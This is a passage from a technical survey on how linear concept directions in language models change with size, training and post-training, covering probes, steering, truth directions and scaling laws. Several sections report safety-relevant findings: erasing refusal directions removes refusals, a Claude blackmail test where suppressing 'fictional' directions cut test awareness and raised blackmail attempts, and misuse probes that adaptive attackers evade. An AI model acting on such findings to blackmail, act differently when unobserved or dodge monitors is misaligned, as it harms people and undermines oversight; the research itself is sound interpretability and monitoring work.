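Larger models have wider activations, which can hold more concept directions with little interference between them. Longer training strengthens the part of a concept that stays the same across contexts, and gives the model time to learn the facts needed to tell truth from falsehood. Mathematical models of these processes reproduce some of the observed trends, but none of them readily explains why LLaMA-2's directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are nearly opposite at 13B parameters but aligned at 70B.

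### Interference between concepts

A layer with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably has to represent far more concepts than that. It can represent more by letting the directions overlap slightly. If two vectors have entries that are each +1/√d or −1/√d at random, their overlap, measured by cosine, is the average of d random signs, so its typical size is 1/√d. That is 0.016 at a width of 4,096, as in LLaMA-2 7B, and 0.011 at 8,192, as in the 70B model.

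Small overlaps matter because they add up. Suppose that an activation is the sum of the directions a₁, a₂, … for all the concepts in a text, each multiplied by its strength z. A probe bᵢ for concept i then reads

zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other concepts. That sum is the interference. If 100 other concepts are present at strength 1 and all the directions are random, the interference is typically √100 × 0.016 = 0.16 at the smaller width and 0.11 at the larger one, compared with a signal of 1. The concept is easier to read in the wider layer even if nothing else about the model has changed. Steering should have fewer side effects there too, because adding aᵢ shifts the reading of every other concept j by bⱼ·aᵢ. (The comparisons of steering across model sizes didn't measure side effects at each size, so they don't test this.)

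If interference were the only source of probe error and the number of active concepts stayed the same, the separation between true and false statements would grow as the square root of width. Qwen2.5's largest model is about nine times as wide as its smallest, so the separation would triple. Wu and Wei's last-token probe errors imply that it grew by a factor of about 2.4, which is reasonably close. But readability also improved during OLMo-3 7B's training, when width was fixed, so width can't be the only cause, and the rough match in Qwen2.5 may be a coincidence.

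### How many concepts can a layer hold?

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove limits on how many concepts a layer can store if linear probes have to read all of them. They assume that activations are exact sums of concept directions, each scaled by a strength between −1 and 1, and that at most k of the m concepts are present in any one text. Each probe has to recover its concept's strength to within ε for every allowed combination of concepts.

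Their construction uses random directions. If no two of them have a cosine above ε/k, then k concepts together can't disturb a reading by more than ε. Their proof shows that such a set exists when

d ≥ 4k²·ln(m)/ε²

With k = 5 and ε = 0.5, which is just enough to tell "absent" (0) from "present" (1), a width of 4,096 is enough for about 28,000 concepts and a width of 8,192 for about 780 million, because doubling the width squares the number. The guarantee is much weaker when more concepts are present at once. With k = 10, the formula gives only 13 concepts at a width of 4,096, far fewer than the 4,096 the layer could hold on perpendicular directions.

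Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement can do much better, because the width has to grow at least in proportion to (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Their proof uses the table of all the products bᵢ·aⱼ. For the probes to work, this table has to be close to 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which is impossible if the vectors have too few dimensions. If the layer is too narrow, some probe overlaps noticeably with at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so a text containing those k concepts shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

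Nonlinear decoding needs much less width than linear decoding. Older results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough for an algorithm that searches for the simplest explanation of the activation. If texts contained twice as many concepts at once, a layer would need roughly four times the width for linear probes but only about twice the width for this algorithm. Adding a threshold and a standard activation function to each probe doesn't remove the gap.

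The proofs also show that different concepts' directions don't have to be perpendicular. A probe for one concept only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others. For example, two directions with a cosine of 0.81, the highest value reported earlier between lying and sycophancy, can both be read without interference. But each probe has to be about 1.7 times as long as for perpendicular directions, which amplifies any other noise by the same factor.

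These results describe what a layer could store, but training may not find such an arrangement. They also can't explain why a concept's direction becomes more consistent across contexts. If an activation is an exact sum of concept directions, changing one concept always adds the same vector, so the abstraction score c is 1 at every width. Explaining values below 1 requires a model in which a concept's direction can depend on its context.

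### How consistency develops during training

Yang and colleagues analysed a network simple enough for them to calculate c at every moment of training. It multiplies the input by one matrix to get a hidden activation, then multiplies that activation by a second matrix to get the output, with no nonlinear step. The data vary in two binary concepts, shape and colour, and training reduces the squared distance between the outputs and the targets.

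For shape, c depends on the relative sizes of the shared part S (the signal) and the part D that flips with colour (the interaction). If ν = ‖D‖²/‖S‖², the earlier formula becomes c = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

The inputs and targets have their own ratios, νx and νy. With enough training, the ratio in the hidden layer approaches the geometric mean of the two, which gives a final score of

c∞ = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy))

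If νx = 0.25 and νy = 0.04, the inputs and targets have scores of 0.60 and 0.92. The geometric mean of the two ratios is √0.01 = 0.1, so c∞ = 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82. If either ratio is zero, c∞ is 1, so a strong interaction in the inputs doesn't lower c∞ when the targets have none. This formula shows how c can settle below 1, whereas earlier proofs, including one by Jiang and colleagues, predicted that it reaches 1 at the end of training.

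### Why c can peak and then fall

The signal and the interaction both start small and grow exponentially. Each grows at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. In the example, νxνy = 0.01, so the signal grows at 100 times the rate of the interaction, and c quickly approaches 1. Once the network predicts shape well, little error remains to drive the signal, so its growth slows. The interaction is still growing exponentially and partly catches up, which lowers c.

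The exact solution makes it possible to follow an example. Let s and n be the squared lengths of the signal and the interaction, in suitable units, and let T be training time, scaled so that s at first grows by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 per unit. Then

s²/2 + 2s + ln s = constant + T

n²/2 + 2n + ln n = constant + νxνy·T

Starting both at 0.01 gives:

| T | Signal, s | Interaction, n | c |
|---|---|---|---|
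| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 9.4 | 0.020 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 1.7 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 139 | 12 | 0.84 |
| Limit | | | 0.82 |

The size of the starting weights affects the peak but not the final value. If s and n both start at 1 instead of 0.01, c never rises above 0.86. If they start smaller, the peak is closer to 1 and lasts longer, because the interaction takes longer to become noticeable. In this example, each tenfold reduction adds about 230 units of time near the peak. A network with very small starting weights could therefore look perfectly consistent throughout any realistic training run, even though its score would eventually fall.

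Yang and colleagues found similar behaviour in networks that don't meet their assumptions. They trained a small convolutional network on images of red and blue cubes and spheres. The network's score changed direction during training and levelled off well below 1. They also trained small residual networks, a more modern design for images, with starting weights at four different scales. The peak score was lower for larger starting weights, as the theory predicts.

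Such a fall would be harder to notice in a language model, because probe accuracy may not fall with c. Transfer depends on c times the distance between the classes, and in the example this product more than triples between T = 70 and T = 10,000. A probe will therefore transfer better even as the directions become less aligned, unless the scatter within each class grows as quickly as the product. So the transfer accuracy for morality in OLMo-2 1B, which levelled off without falling, is compatible with either a steady or a falling c. The checkpoint experiments described earlier didn't measure c between contexts, so we can't tell from them whether it peaks.

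### Does depth explain the effect of size?

With L hidden layers instead of one, the targets have more influence on the last layer. Under the assumption that all layers strengthen a component by the same factor, the final ratio in the last hidden layer is

ν∞ = νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1))

With the same inputs and targets as before, c∞ is 0.82 for one hidden layer, 0.88 for three and 0.91 for nine, and it can't exceed the targets' 0.92. Extra layers raise c∞ only because these targets are more consistent than the inputs, and they would lower it if the inputs were more consistent.

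Within one network, the ratio changes by the same factor from each layer to the next. If a concept's direction reverses between contexts in the inputs, its directions in those contexts can therefore become perpendicular and then aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark found this sequence for city statements and their negations in LLaMA-2-13B. Yang and colleagues also found that scores rise through the layers of their residual networks and of a pretrained DINOv3. The final score of the residual networks also rose as their depth increased from two blocks of layers to eight.

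But depth has little effect once a network has dozens of layers. LLaMA-2 13B has 40 layers and the 70B model has 80. If the inputs have c = −0.8, as in the earlier example of opposite number comparisons, and νy is still 0.04, the formula gives a final score of 0.913 for 40 layers and 0.918 for 80. Width doesn't appear in the formula. So this theory, applied to fully trained networks, doesn't predict the large change between 13B and 70B.

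The smaller model may be at an earlier stage of the same process, which could explain the change. Before the signal overtakes the interaction, c can be low or negative, and a larger model may get further in that process on the same amount of text. This would fit Llama 3 8B, a smaller model trained on much more text, which already has the common direction. This explanation is still a guess, and testing it would require measuring c at many checkpoints of several models from one family.

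### The effect of nonlinear steps

Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's value, and this can create an interaction where none existed. Take two neurons and write shape as +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and colour as +1 for red and −1 for blue. One neuron computes shape + colour and the other shape − colour. Changing a circle into a square raises both neurons by 2 in either colour, so c = 1. Now apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

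| | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The shape direction is now (2, 0) among the red shapes and (0, 2) among the blue ones, so c has fallen from 1 to 0. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, in very wide networks, the nonlinear step multiplies c by a factor between 0 and 1 if it uses leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of removing them) or a smooth S-shaped function.

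The activation function also affects what a network learns. With the S-shaped function, the final score stays close to the linear formula under suitable settings. With ReLU, the score depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. Targets without any interaction guarantee c = 1 in the linear network. In the ReLU network, they guarantee it only for the values before ReLU is applied, and only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the signal. Yang and colleagues suggest that this dependence on inputs may help language models, because the next word in real text is a noisy target.

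The Gemma 4 E2B experiment described earlier tested whether nonlinear steps lower c in a pretrained model. Removing the nonlinear function from the block just before the measured activations raised the average c over the bilingual concepts from 0.207 to 0.242. Probe accuracy got worse for only one concept, French to Spanish, where it fell from 0.850 to 0.838. The same change in DINOv3 raised the score for shape or left it unchanged at each of the 24 layers.

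These results agree with the theory but don't test it closely. The proof compares the same neurons before and after a nonlinear step, while the experiment measures the residual stream after the whole block has added its output. Removing the function may also change how much the block contributes. Both models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that the proof doesn't cover.

The theory describes language models least well for truth. Whether "The capital of France is Rome" is true depends on how the subject and the answer combine. A linear network that receives their embeddings can't compute this, so training would have no truth signal to strengthen. A theory of truth directions therefore has to explain how that signal first arises.

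### Why predicting text could require a truth signal

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

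They looked for this pattern in a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled about 71,000 event mentions as certainly true or certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs, compared with 0.044%). But in labelling schemes of this kind, "certainly false" marks an event that the text says did not happen, such as an attack that never took place. An accurate article can contain many such events, so the count is weak evidence that falsehoods cluster.

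Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language with the pattern they proposed. Each training example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first attribute and decide how confident to be about the second. When there are many possible attributes, this check saves up to

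−ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per prediction. That is 1 bit when half of the examples are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, so a mostly truthful text gives the model little incentive to represent truth.

### How a mismatch becomes a direction

Their simplest model has a single attention layer that averages information from the tokens so far. During training it learns to turn each subject into its correct attribute minus the subject itself, and each attribute into its subject minus the attribute itself:

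France → Paris − France

Paris → France − Paris

The two outputs cancel for a true pair such as "France, Paris", but for "France, Rome" they leave a remainder, Paris − France + Italy − Rome, which makes the activation vector longer.

The remainder differs for each false pair, so no single direction captures it. Layer normalization changes this by dividing every activation by its length. Suppose every activation contains a fixed component of length 1, such as the one that marks a token's position. If all the learned weights are 1, the activation's squared length at the first attribute is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. After normalization, the fixed component is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones, and a linear probe along it separates the two perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization no linear probe can separate them. The division also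 makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair, so the signal affects the output.

The model must learn the facts before this mechanism can work, because nothing can cancel until it has associated France with Paris. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parts of a one-layer model on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99, it memorised the facts within 1,000 training steps. A probe could not separate true from false until about step 7,500, when the separation appeared abruptly. At about the same time, the model stopped confidently predicting the correct second attribute after a false first one. The delay was longer at higher values of ρ. The separation still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but not when every example was true.

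Width mattered up to a point. The table gives the probe's AUROC at the second subject at the end of training:

| Width | 512 subjects | 4,096 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

A width of 32 was too small for either set of facts, and 64 was noticeably worse for the larger set, as expected if the facts and the truth signal share limited space. Increasing the width from 128 to 256 brought no further gain. This pattern looks more like a minimum width requirement than the steady improvement with size that Wu and Wei measured.

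### Does this happen in pretrained models?

Some of the predictions hold in Llama 3 8B. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete statements about which language someone speaks. It gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false statements than after two true ones. When they added three times the difference between its average activations for true and false statements at layer 11, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false statements. So earlier statements affect how much the model relies on its stored knowledge, and its truth direction influences this. But the model could have learned this behavior from any kind of consistency in text, and neither test shows that it came from false statements clustering together.

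Pythia 6.9B gives a more direct test of the order of events. At each checkpoint, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe predicted whether the preceding statements were true. The last two columns below show how far each measure had moved from its starting point (0 for completions, 0.5 for the probe's AUROC) towards its final value.

| Step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Completions, share of final | AUROC, share of final |
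|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.467 | 1% | None |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.587 | 28% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.667 | 63% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.754 | 75% | 77% |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.802 | 88% | 91% |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.831 | 100% | 100% |

Ravfogel and colleagues say this resembles the two phases with more overlap, but on this scale the truth signal hardly lags behind the facts at all. They suggest that the phases blur because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. If the truth signal for each fact followed shortly after the model learned it, the averages could rise together, but they could also rise together if the two abilities improved at the same time. Tracking individual facts across checkpoints would distinguish these explanations. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually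 over many layers, so the model probably computes truth in some other way.

In the theory, a model has to learn a fact before it can detect a contradiction, and this part is the most likely to carry over. It would explain why truth becomes more readable in larger models, which have learned more facts, and why Bao and colleagues found that consistency across negation follows capability more closely than size. But it doesn't explain why one direction works for so many kinds of statement. The artificial language has a single kind of fact and no negation. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on English sentences, and those models again learned the facts first, but the training used one relation at a time. A model trained this way could form a separate truth direction for each relation, whereas in LLaMA-2 13B and 70B a probe trained on number comparisons also works on Spanish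 translations.

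## Can the trends be extended to frontier models?

Probe error will probably keep falling in models larger than those tested so far, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Laws fitted to small open models predict probe error fairly well in larger models of the same family, up to 72 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable ones companies offer, differ from those models in size, training and often design. Researchers have found directions in proprietary models that affect what the models do, but they haven't measured how these directions change with size. Training after pretraining also complicates extrapolation, because it preserves some concept directions and changes others.

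### Predicting the next model in a family

To test their size law, Wu and Wei fitted it to the three or more smallest models in a family and used it to predict the probe error of the next larger model. They made 72 predictions, covering six tasks and two types of probe in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. The law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the errors of the two largest fitted models, plotted against the logarithm of size, came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

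Each prediction is only one step up in size within a family of open base models, and two thirds of the predictions are for Qwen2.5. Neighbouring sizes also differ so little that a prediction is unlikely to be far off. Wu and Wei therefore compared the law with the assumption that the next model has the same error as the largest one fitted. The law came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the no-change assumption. A relative margin is also a fairer test than an absolute one when errors are small. On general harm, the fitted error at 72B is 0.009, so even predicting zero error would count as "within 0.02".

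The difference between the two methods is clearer when extrapolating further. Wu and Wei fitted the law to the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and used it to predict results for the four larger models, for 11 combinations of probe and task. The table gives the share of predictions within 0.02 of the measured values.

| Model predicted | Size law | No change from 3B |
|---|---|---|
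| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

At 7B, the law predicts no better than assuming no change, but its accuracy stays about the same up to 72B, while the no-change assumption becomes inaccurate. A power law drawn through only the 1.5B and 3B models did nearly as well: 59% of its predictions for the 32B and 72B models were within 0.02, compared with 68% for the law fitted to all three models. Most of the predictive power therefore seems to come from assuming that error falls by a constant percentage each time model size doubles.

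These predictions are for probes trained on as many labels as possible. Predictions for fewer labels were worse. The combined law for size and labels, fitted to the same three models, came within 0.02 of only 39% of the measurements at 32B and 72B.

The laws can still help with practical choices. For example, if a probe on a 7B model isn't good enough, its developer can collect more labels or move to a 14B model. Wu and Wei measured the cost of each option as the number of parameters times the number of labels. In 45 cases where one option cost at least twice as much as the other, choosing by the laws gave the cheaper option 33 times. The simpler rule of moving to the larger model once extra labels stop helping gave it 26 times. Two formulas adapted from research on pretraining loss gave it 17 and 20 times, both below what random choice would be expected to achieve.

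### An illustration at one trillion parameters

The largest Qwen2.5 model has 72.7 billion parameters, and the all-layer probe's error on truth is 0.056. A model with one trillion parameters would be about 14 times as large, or 3.8 doublings. If the error kept falling at Qwen2.5's rate, it would reach

0.056 × 0.86^3.8 ≈ 0.032

The other families' rates give different answers from the same starting point:

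| Rate taken from | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Error at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (steepest) | 0.76 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 | 0.032 |
| Ministral-3 (shallowest) | 0.93 | 0.043 |

This extrapolation is arithmetic, not a forecast. Its length is not the main problem, since Wu and Wei tested the jump from 3B to 72B, which covers 4.6 doublings. The uncertainty in Qwen2.5's exponent also matters little, because its standard error of 0.02 changes the answer by about 5%.

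The exact shape of the curve also makes less difference than the choice of family. At one trillion parameters, the fitted power law gives an error of 0.033. If separation instead grows by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size, as in the alternative described earlier, the error is about 0.028. But the three rates in the table give errors that differ by a factor of two.

The error could also stop falling at a floor that isn't visible yet. Wu and Wei found no sign of a floor for truth in models with up to 72B parameters. But the truth labels come from Wikidata, an online database that probably contains mistakes, and wrong labels also create a floor. These mistakes matter more as the error approaches 0.02.

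### Why the illustration is hard to apply

Most companies don't publish the parameter counts of their frontier models, so outsiders can't place them on the trend line. Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of size. Many large models are mixtures of experts, and their probe error seems to match that of an ordinary model whose size is between their active and total parameter counts. The two that Wu and Wei compared with ordinary models lie 60% and 70% of the way from the active count to the total on a logarithmic scale. A model with one trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would then behave like an ordinary one with roughly 310 to 440 billion. At Qwen2.5's rate, its error would be about 0.04 instead of the 0.032 expected from its total count.

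Models of the same size can also differ greatly because of their training. Among three models with up to 4 billion parameters from the older Qwen1.5 family, the lowest last-token probe error was 0.14. The trend line for Qwen3.5 gives about 0.08 at 4 billion.

The final stages of pretraining can reduce probe error as much as a large increase in model size. OLMo-3's developers pretrain in stages, and Wu and Wei probed the models after the first stage and again at release. The last-token probe's error on truth fell from 0.151 to 0.111 at 7B, and from 0.103 to 0.072 at 32B. At the rate OLMo-3's error falls with size, the same reduction would take between one and a half and two doublings of parameter count. A law based only on parameter count can't account for the effect of these later stages, and Wu and Wei suggest that a future law should include the length of training.

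A frontier developer could avoid some of these problems by probing smaller models built with the same recipe as its next large model. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have access to those models' activations.

### What post-training changes

The models that people use have gone through post-training as well as pretraining. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and may continue with training on human preferences or rewards. Most size comparisons for probes use base models, so applying their results to the models people use depends partly on whether directions remain after post-training.

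Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared directions for truth in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They computed each direction as a difference of means at the last token of a prompt that asks the model to label a statement. The two versions' directions had a high cosine similarity and gave similar results when transferred from one version to the other. Across six datasets, a probe from base Llama classified statements in the Instruct version with an accuracy between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than the Instruct version's own probe. Steering the Instruct version with the base direction was as effective as steering it with its own, to within 0.04 on a scale where 1 means complete confidence in the opposite label.

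Refusal behaved differently. Du and colleagues built refusal directions from harmful and harmless prompts, then tested each direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by erasing it on harmful prompts and adding it on harmless ones. One direction came from Tülu 3 SFT, which was fine-tuned separately from the same base model.

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after erasing it | Harmless prompts refused after adding it |
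|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct itself | 1% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base direction has almost no effect in Instruct, whether it is added or erased. Erasing doesn't depend on the vector's length, so the direction itself must be different. Part of the difference may arise because Du and colleagues picked the most effective layer and token position separately in each model.

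The base model does have a refusal direction. Adding it to the base model raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%, and adding it to Tülu 3 SFT raised that model's refusals to 85%. But the direction from Tülu 3 SFT works much better in Instruct than the base direction does, even though different developers fine-tuned the two models. Training models to refuse may therefore produce partly similar directions even when the training recipes differ.

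The results for truth suggest that researchers can learn something about post-trained models from trends measured on base models. For refusal, researchers would need to measure the trend after post-training. Du and colleagues tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether larger models preserve directions better.

Post-training can also make a concept easier to read without changing its direction much. With a million labels, supervised fine-tuning and later stages lowered the truth probe's error from 0.111 to 0.096 in OLMo-3 7B and from 0.072 to 0.062 in OLMo-3 32B. Errors for the three post-trained versions of each model were within 0.002 of one another, so nearly all of the gain came from the supervised stage.

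The gain is larger when labels are scarce. Wu and Wei found that laws fitted to base Qwen2.5 models predicted too high an error for the Instruct versions at every size and number of labels, by 0.084 on average. A probe on an Instruct model needs only about one eighteenth as many labels to get halfway to its error floor. The prompt format may explain some of this, because Wu and Wei presented every example as a user's message, which post-trained models have learned to handle and base models may not have.

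The post-trained Qwen3.5 27B didn't show this improvement. Its error was 0.036, slightly above the 0.032 that the trend for base models gives at that size. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can also reduce readability, as it did in the earlier example of a model trained to write correct code. This is a particular concern for frontier models because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

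### Building readable concepts into training

Developers could also train models to keep their concepts readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built a system that labels text with more than 33,000 concepts and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens. Then they inserted a concept module between the model's last layer and its readout, and trained the model to predict the labels as well as the text.

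In this module, each concept has a direction, and the model adds up the directions of the concepts it detects. Write h for the vector that enters the readout, kᵢ for the direction of concept i, cᵢ for its strength, and r for whatever the concepts don't cover. The score for a possible next token with readout weights w is then

h·w = c₁(k₁·w) + c₂(k₂·w) + … + r·w

Each term is the exact contribution of one concept to the score. To suppress a concept, a user can set its strength to zero.

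Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of compute, and all of their interpretability measures improved as compute increased. Models trained with more compute predicted the concept labels more accurately, relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder, and had concept directions that matched their labels more closely. Fits to the small runs predicted three of the four measures for Steerling-8B within what they call tight bounds. The model scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

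This shows that readability can improve with scale when the training objective rewards it, but not what happens in ordinary models, whose objective doesn't reward readable concepts. The measures also track compute, which combines model size with the amount of training data. And because r can carry anything the labels miss, a model could still represent an important concept outside the 33,000 labelled ones. The increasing reliance on labelled concepts is therefore the most relevant trend, since it suggests that less of the prediction passes through r.

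### Directions inside Claude

The most detailed public evidence from a frontier developer is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic summarised in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked the key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

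They found these directions with Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that also produce linear relational embeddings. For a given layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation at one token would change the final activation at that token and every later one. They averaged the result over token positions and a thousand ordinary texts to get one matrix J. If W_U is the readout matrix, then each row of

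W_U·J

is a direction in the layer's activation space, and it corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. The averaging removes effects that occur in only a few contexts, so what remains is a direction whose effect is fairly consistent.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and it chose soccer. When they swapped only the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

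These directions make up a small part of how the model represents a concept, but they can greatly affect its answers. The researchers obtained a vector for each concept by recording the activation when the model was about to answer "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracting the average for other concepts. They split the vector into a part that a few of the word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 6–7% of the vector's variance. At equal strength, swapping the first part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

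The method partly guarantees this result, because it selects directions for their effect on the model's words. A test of behaviour is more informative. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, the researchers erased the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Erasing the directions therefore changed the model's behaviour as well as its words.

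None of this measures a trend in linearity. The method can only find linear directions, so it can't show how much of the model's processing is nonlinear, and Anthropic doesn't publish its models' parameter counts. In one experiment, the researchers told models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, and the concept appeared in the activations more often in larger models. But larger models may just be better at following such an instruction, and the result doesn't show whether the concept's direction is more consistent or easier to read in them.

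### Probes in a deployed model

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash distinguish requests for help with cyberattacks from ordinary requests. This is difficult because legitimate security work often looks much like an attack. Their best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify the request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, though that comparison was highly uncertain.

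Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, partly because their scores were averaged over all tokens. Suppose a linear probe gives harmful tokens a score of +5 and harmless ones −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. With 20 harmful tokens in a prompt of 100, the average is +0.2, and the probe flags the prompt. With the same 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000, the average is −0.99, and the probe doesn't flag it. The scores of individual tokens are the same in both cases, so a failure on long prompts need not mean that the concept's direction has changed.

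Kramár and colleagues addressed the problem by looking for the highest score in any part of the prompt. One of their probes takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the largest. This handled long prompts better, but the probes still did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to avoid detection.

These probes show that a deployed model's activations contain information useful for monitoring. They are weaker evidence about linearity, because many of them, including the best ones, first pass each token's activation through a small neural network. Kramár and colleagues also designed the study to improve detection, not to compare model sizes, so if a probe works better on a later Gemini model, the cause could be better probe design as much as a more readable model.

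### Do directions carry over between models?

If directions carried over between models, researchers could find a direction in an open model and use it in a frontier one. This works for some closely related models, as with the truth direction in base and post-trained Llama. But post-training starts from the base model's weights, so those models share most of their training history. There is no reason to expect separately pretrained models to use the same coordinates, and their activation vectors may have different numbers of entries. For example, a direction from Qwen2.5 7B has too few entries for Qwen2.5 72B.

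A fitted map could translate between them. Suppose that a matrix M turns the activations of a small model, written as rows, into approximations of a large model's activations on the same text:

a_large ≈ a_small·M

The map M carries steering vectors from the small model to the large one and probes from the large model to the small one. A steering vector is a displacement, so a vector θ from the small model becomes θM in the large one. If w is a column of probe weights for the large model, then a_large·w ≈ a_small·(Mw), so Mw is a probe for the small model. This also follows from the difference between displacements and probes that Yao and colleagues describe.

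*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* includes maps of this kind between language models, but scores them on how well they predict activations. A good score doesn't guarantee that the map preserves a particular direction. If the concept accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, a map could lose it completely and still predict the other 99%.

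Larger models might be easier to translate between if their representations were becoming more alike, as the "Platonic representation hypothesis" proposes. The evidence for this depends on how researchers measure similarity. According to *Scale, Drivers, and Limits*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for large models' wider activations and greater choice of layers, both of which can inflate measured similarity. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared, but more capable models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours. They compared vision models with language models, so the result doesn't show whether concept directions transfer better between large language models.
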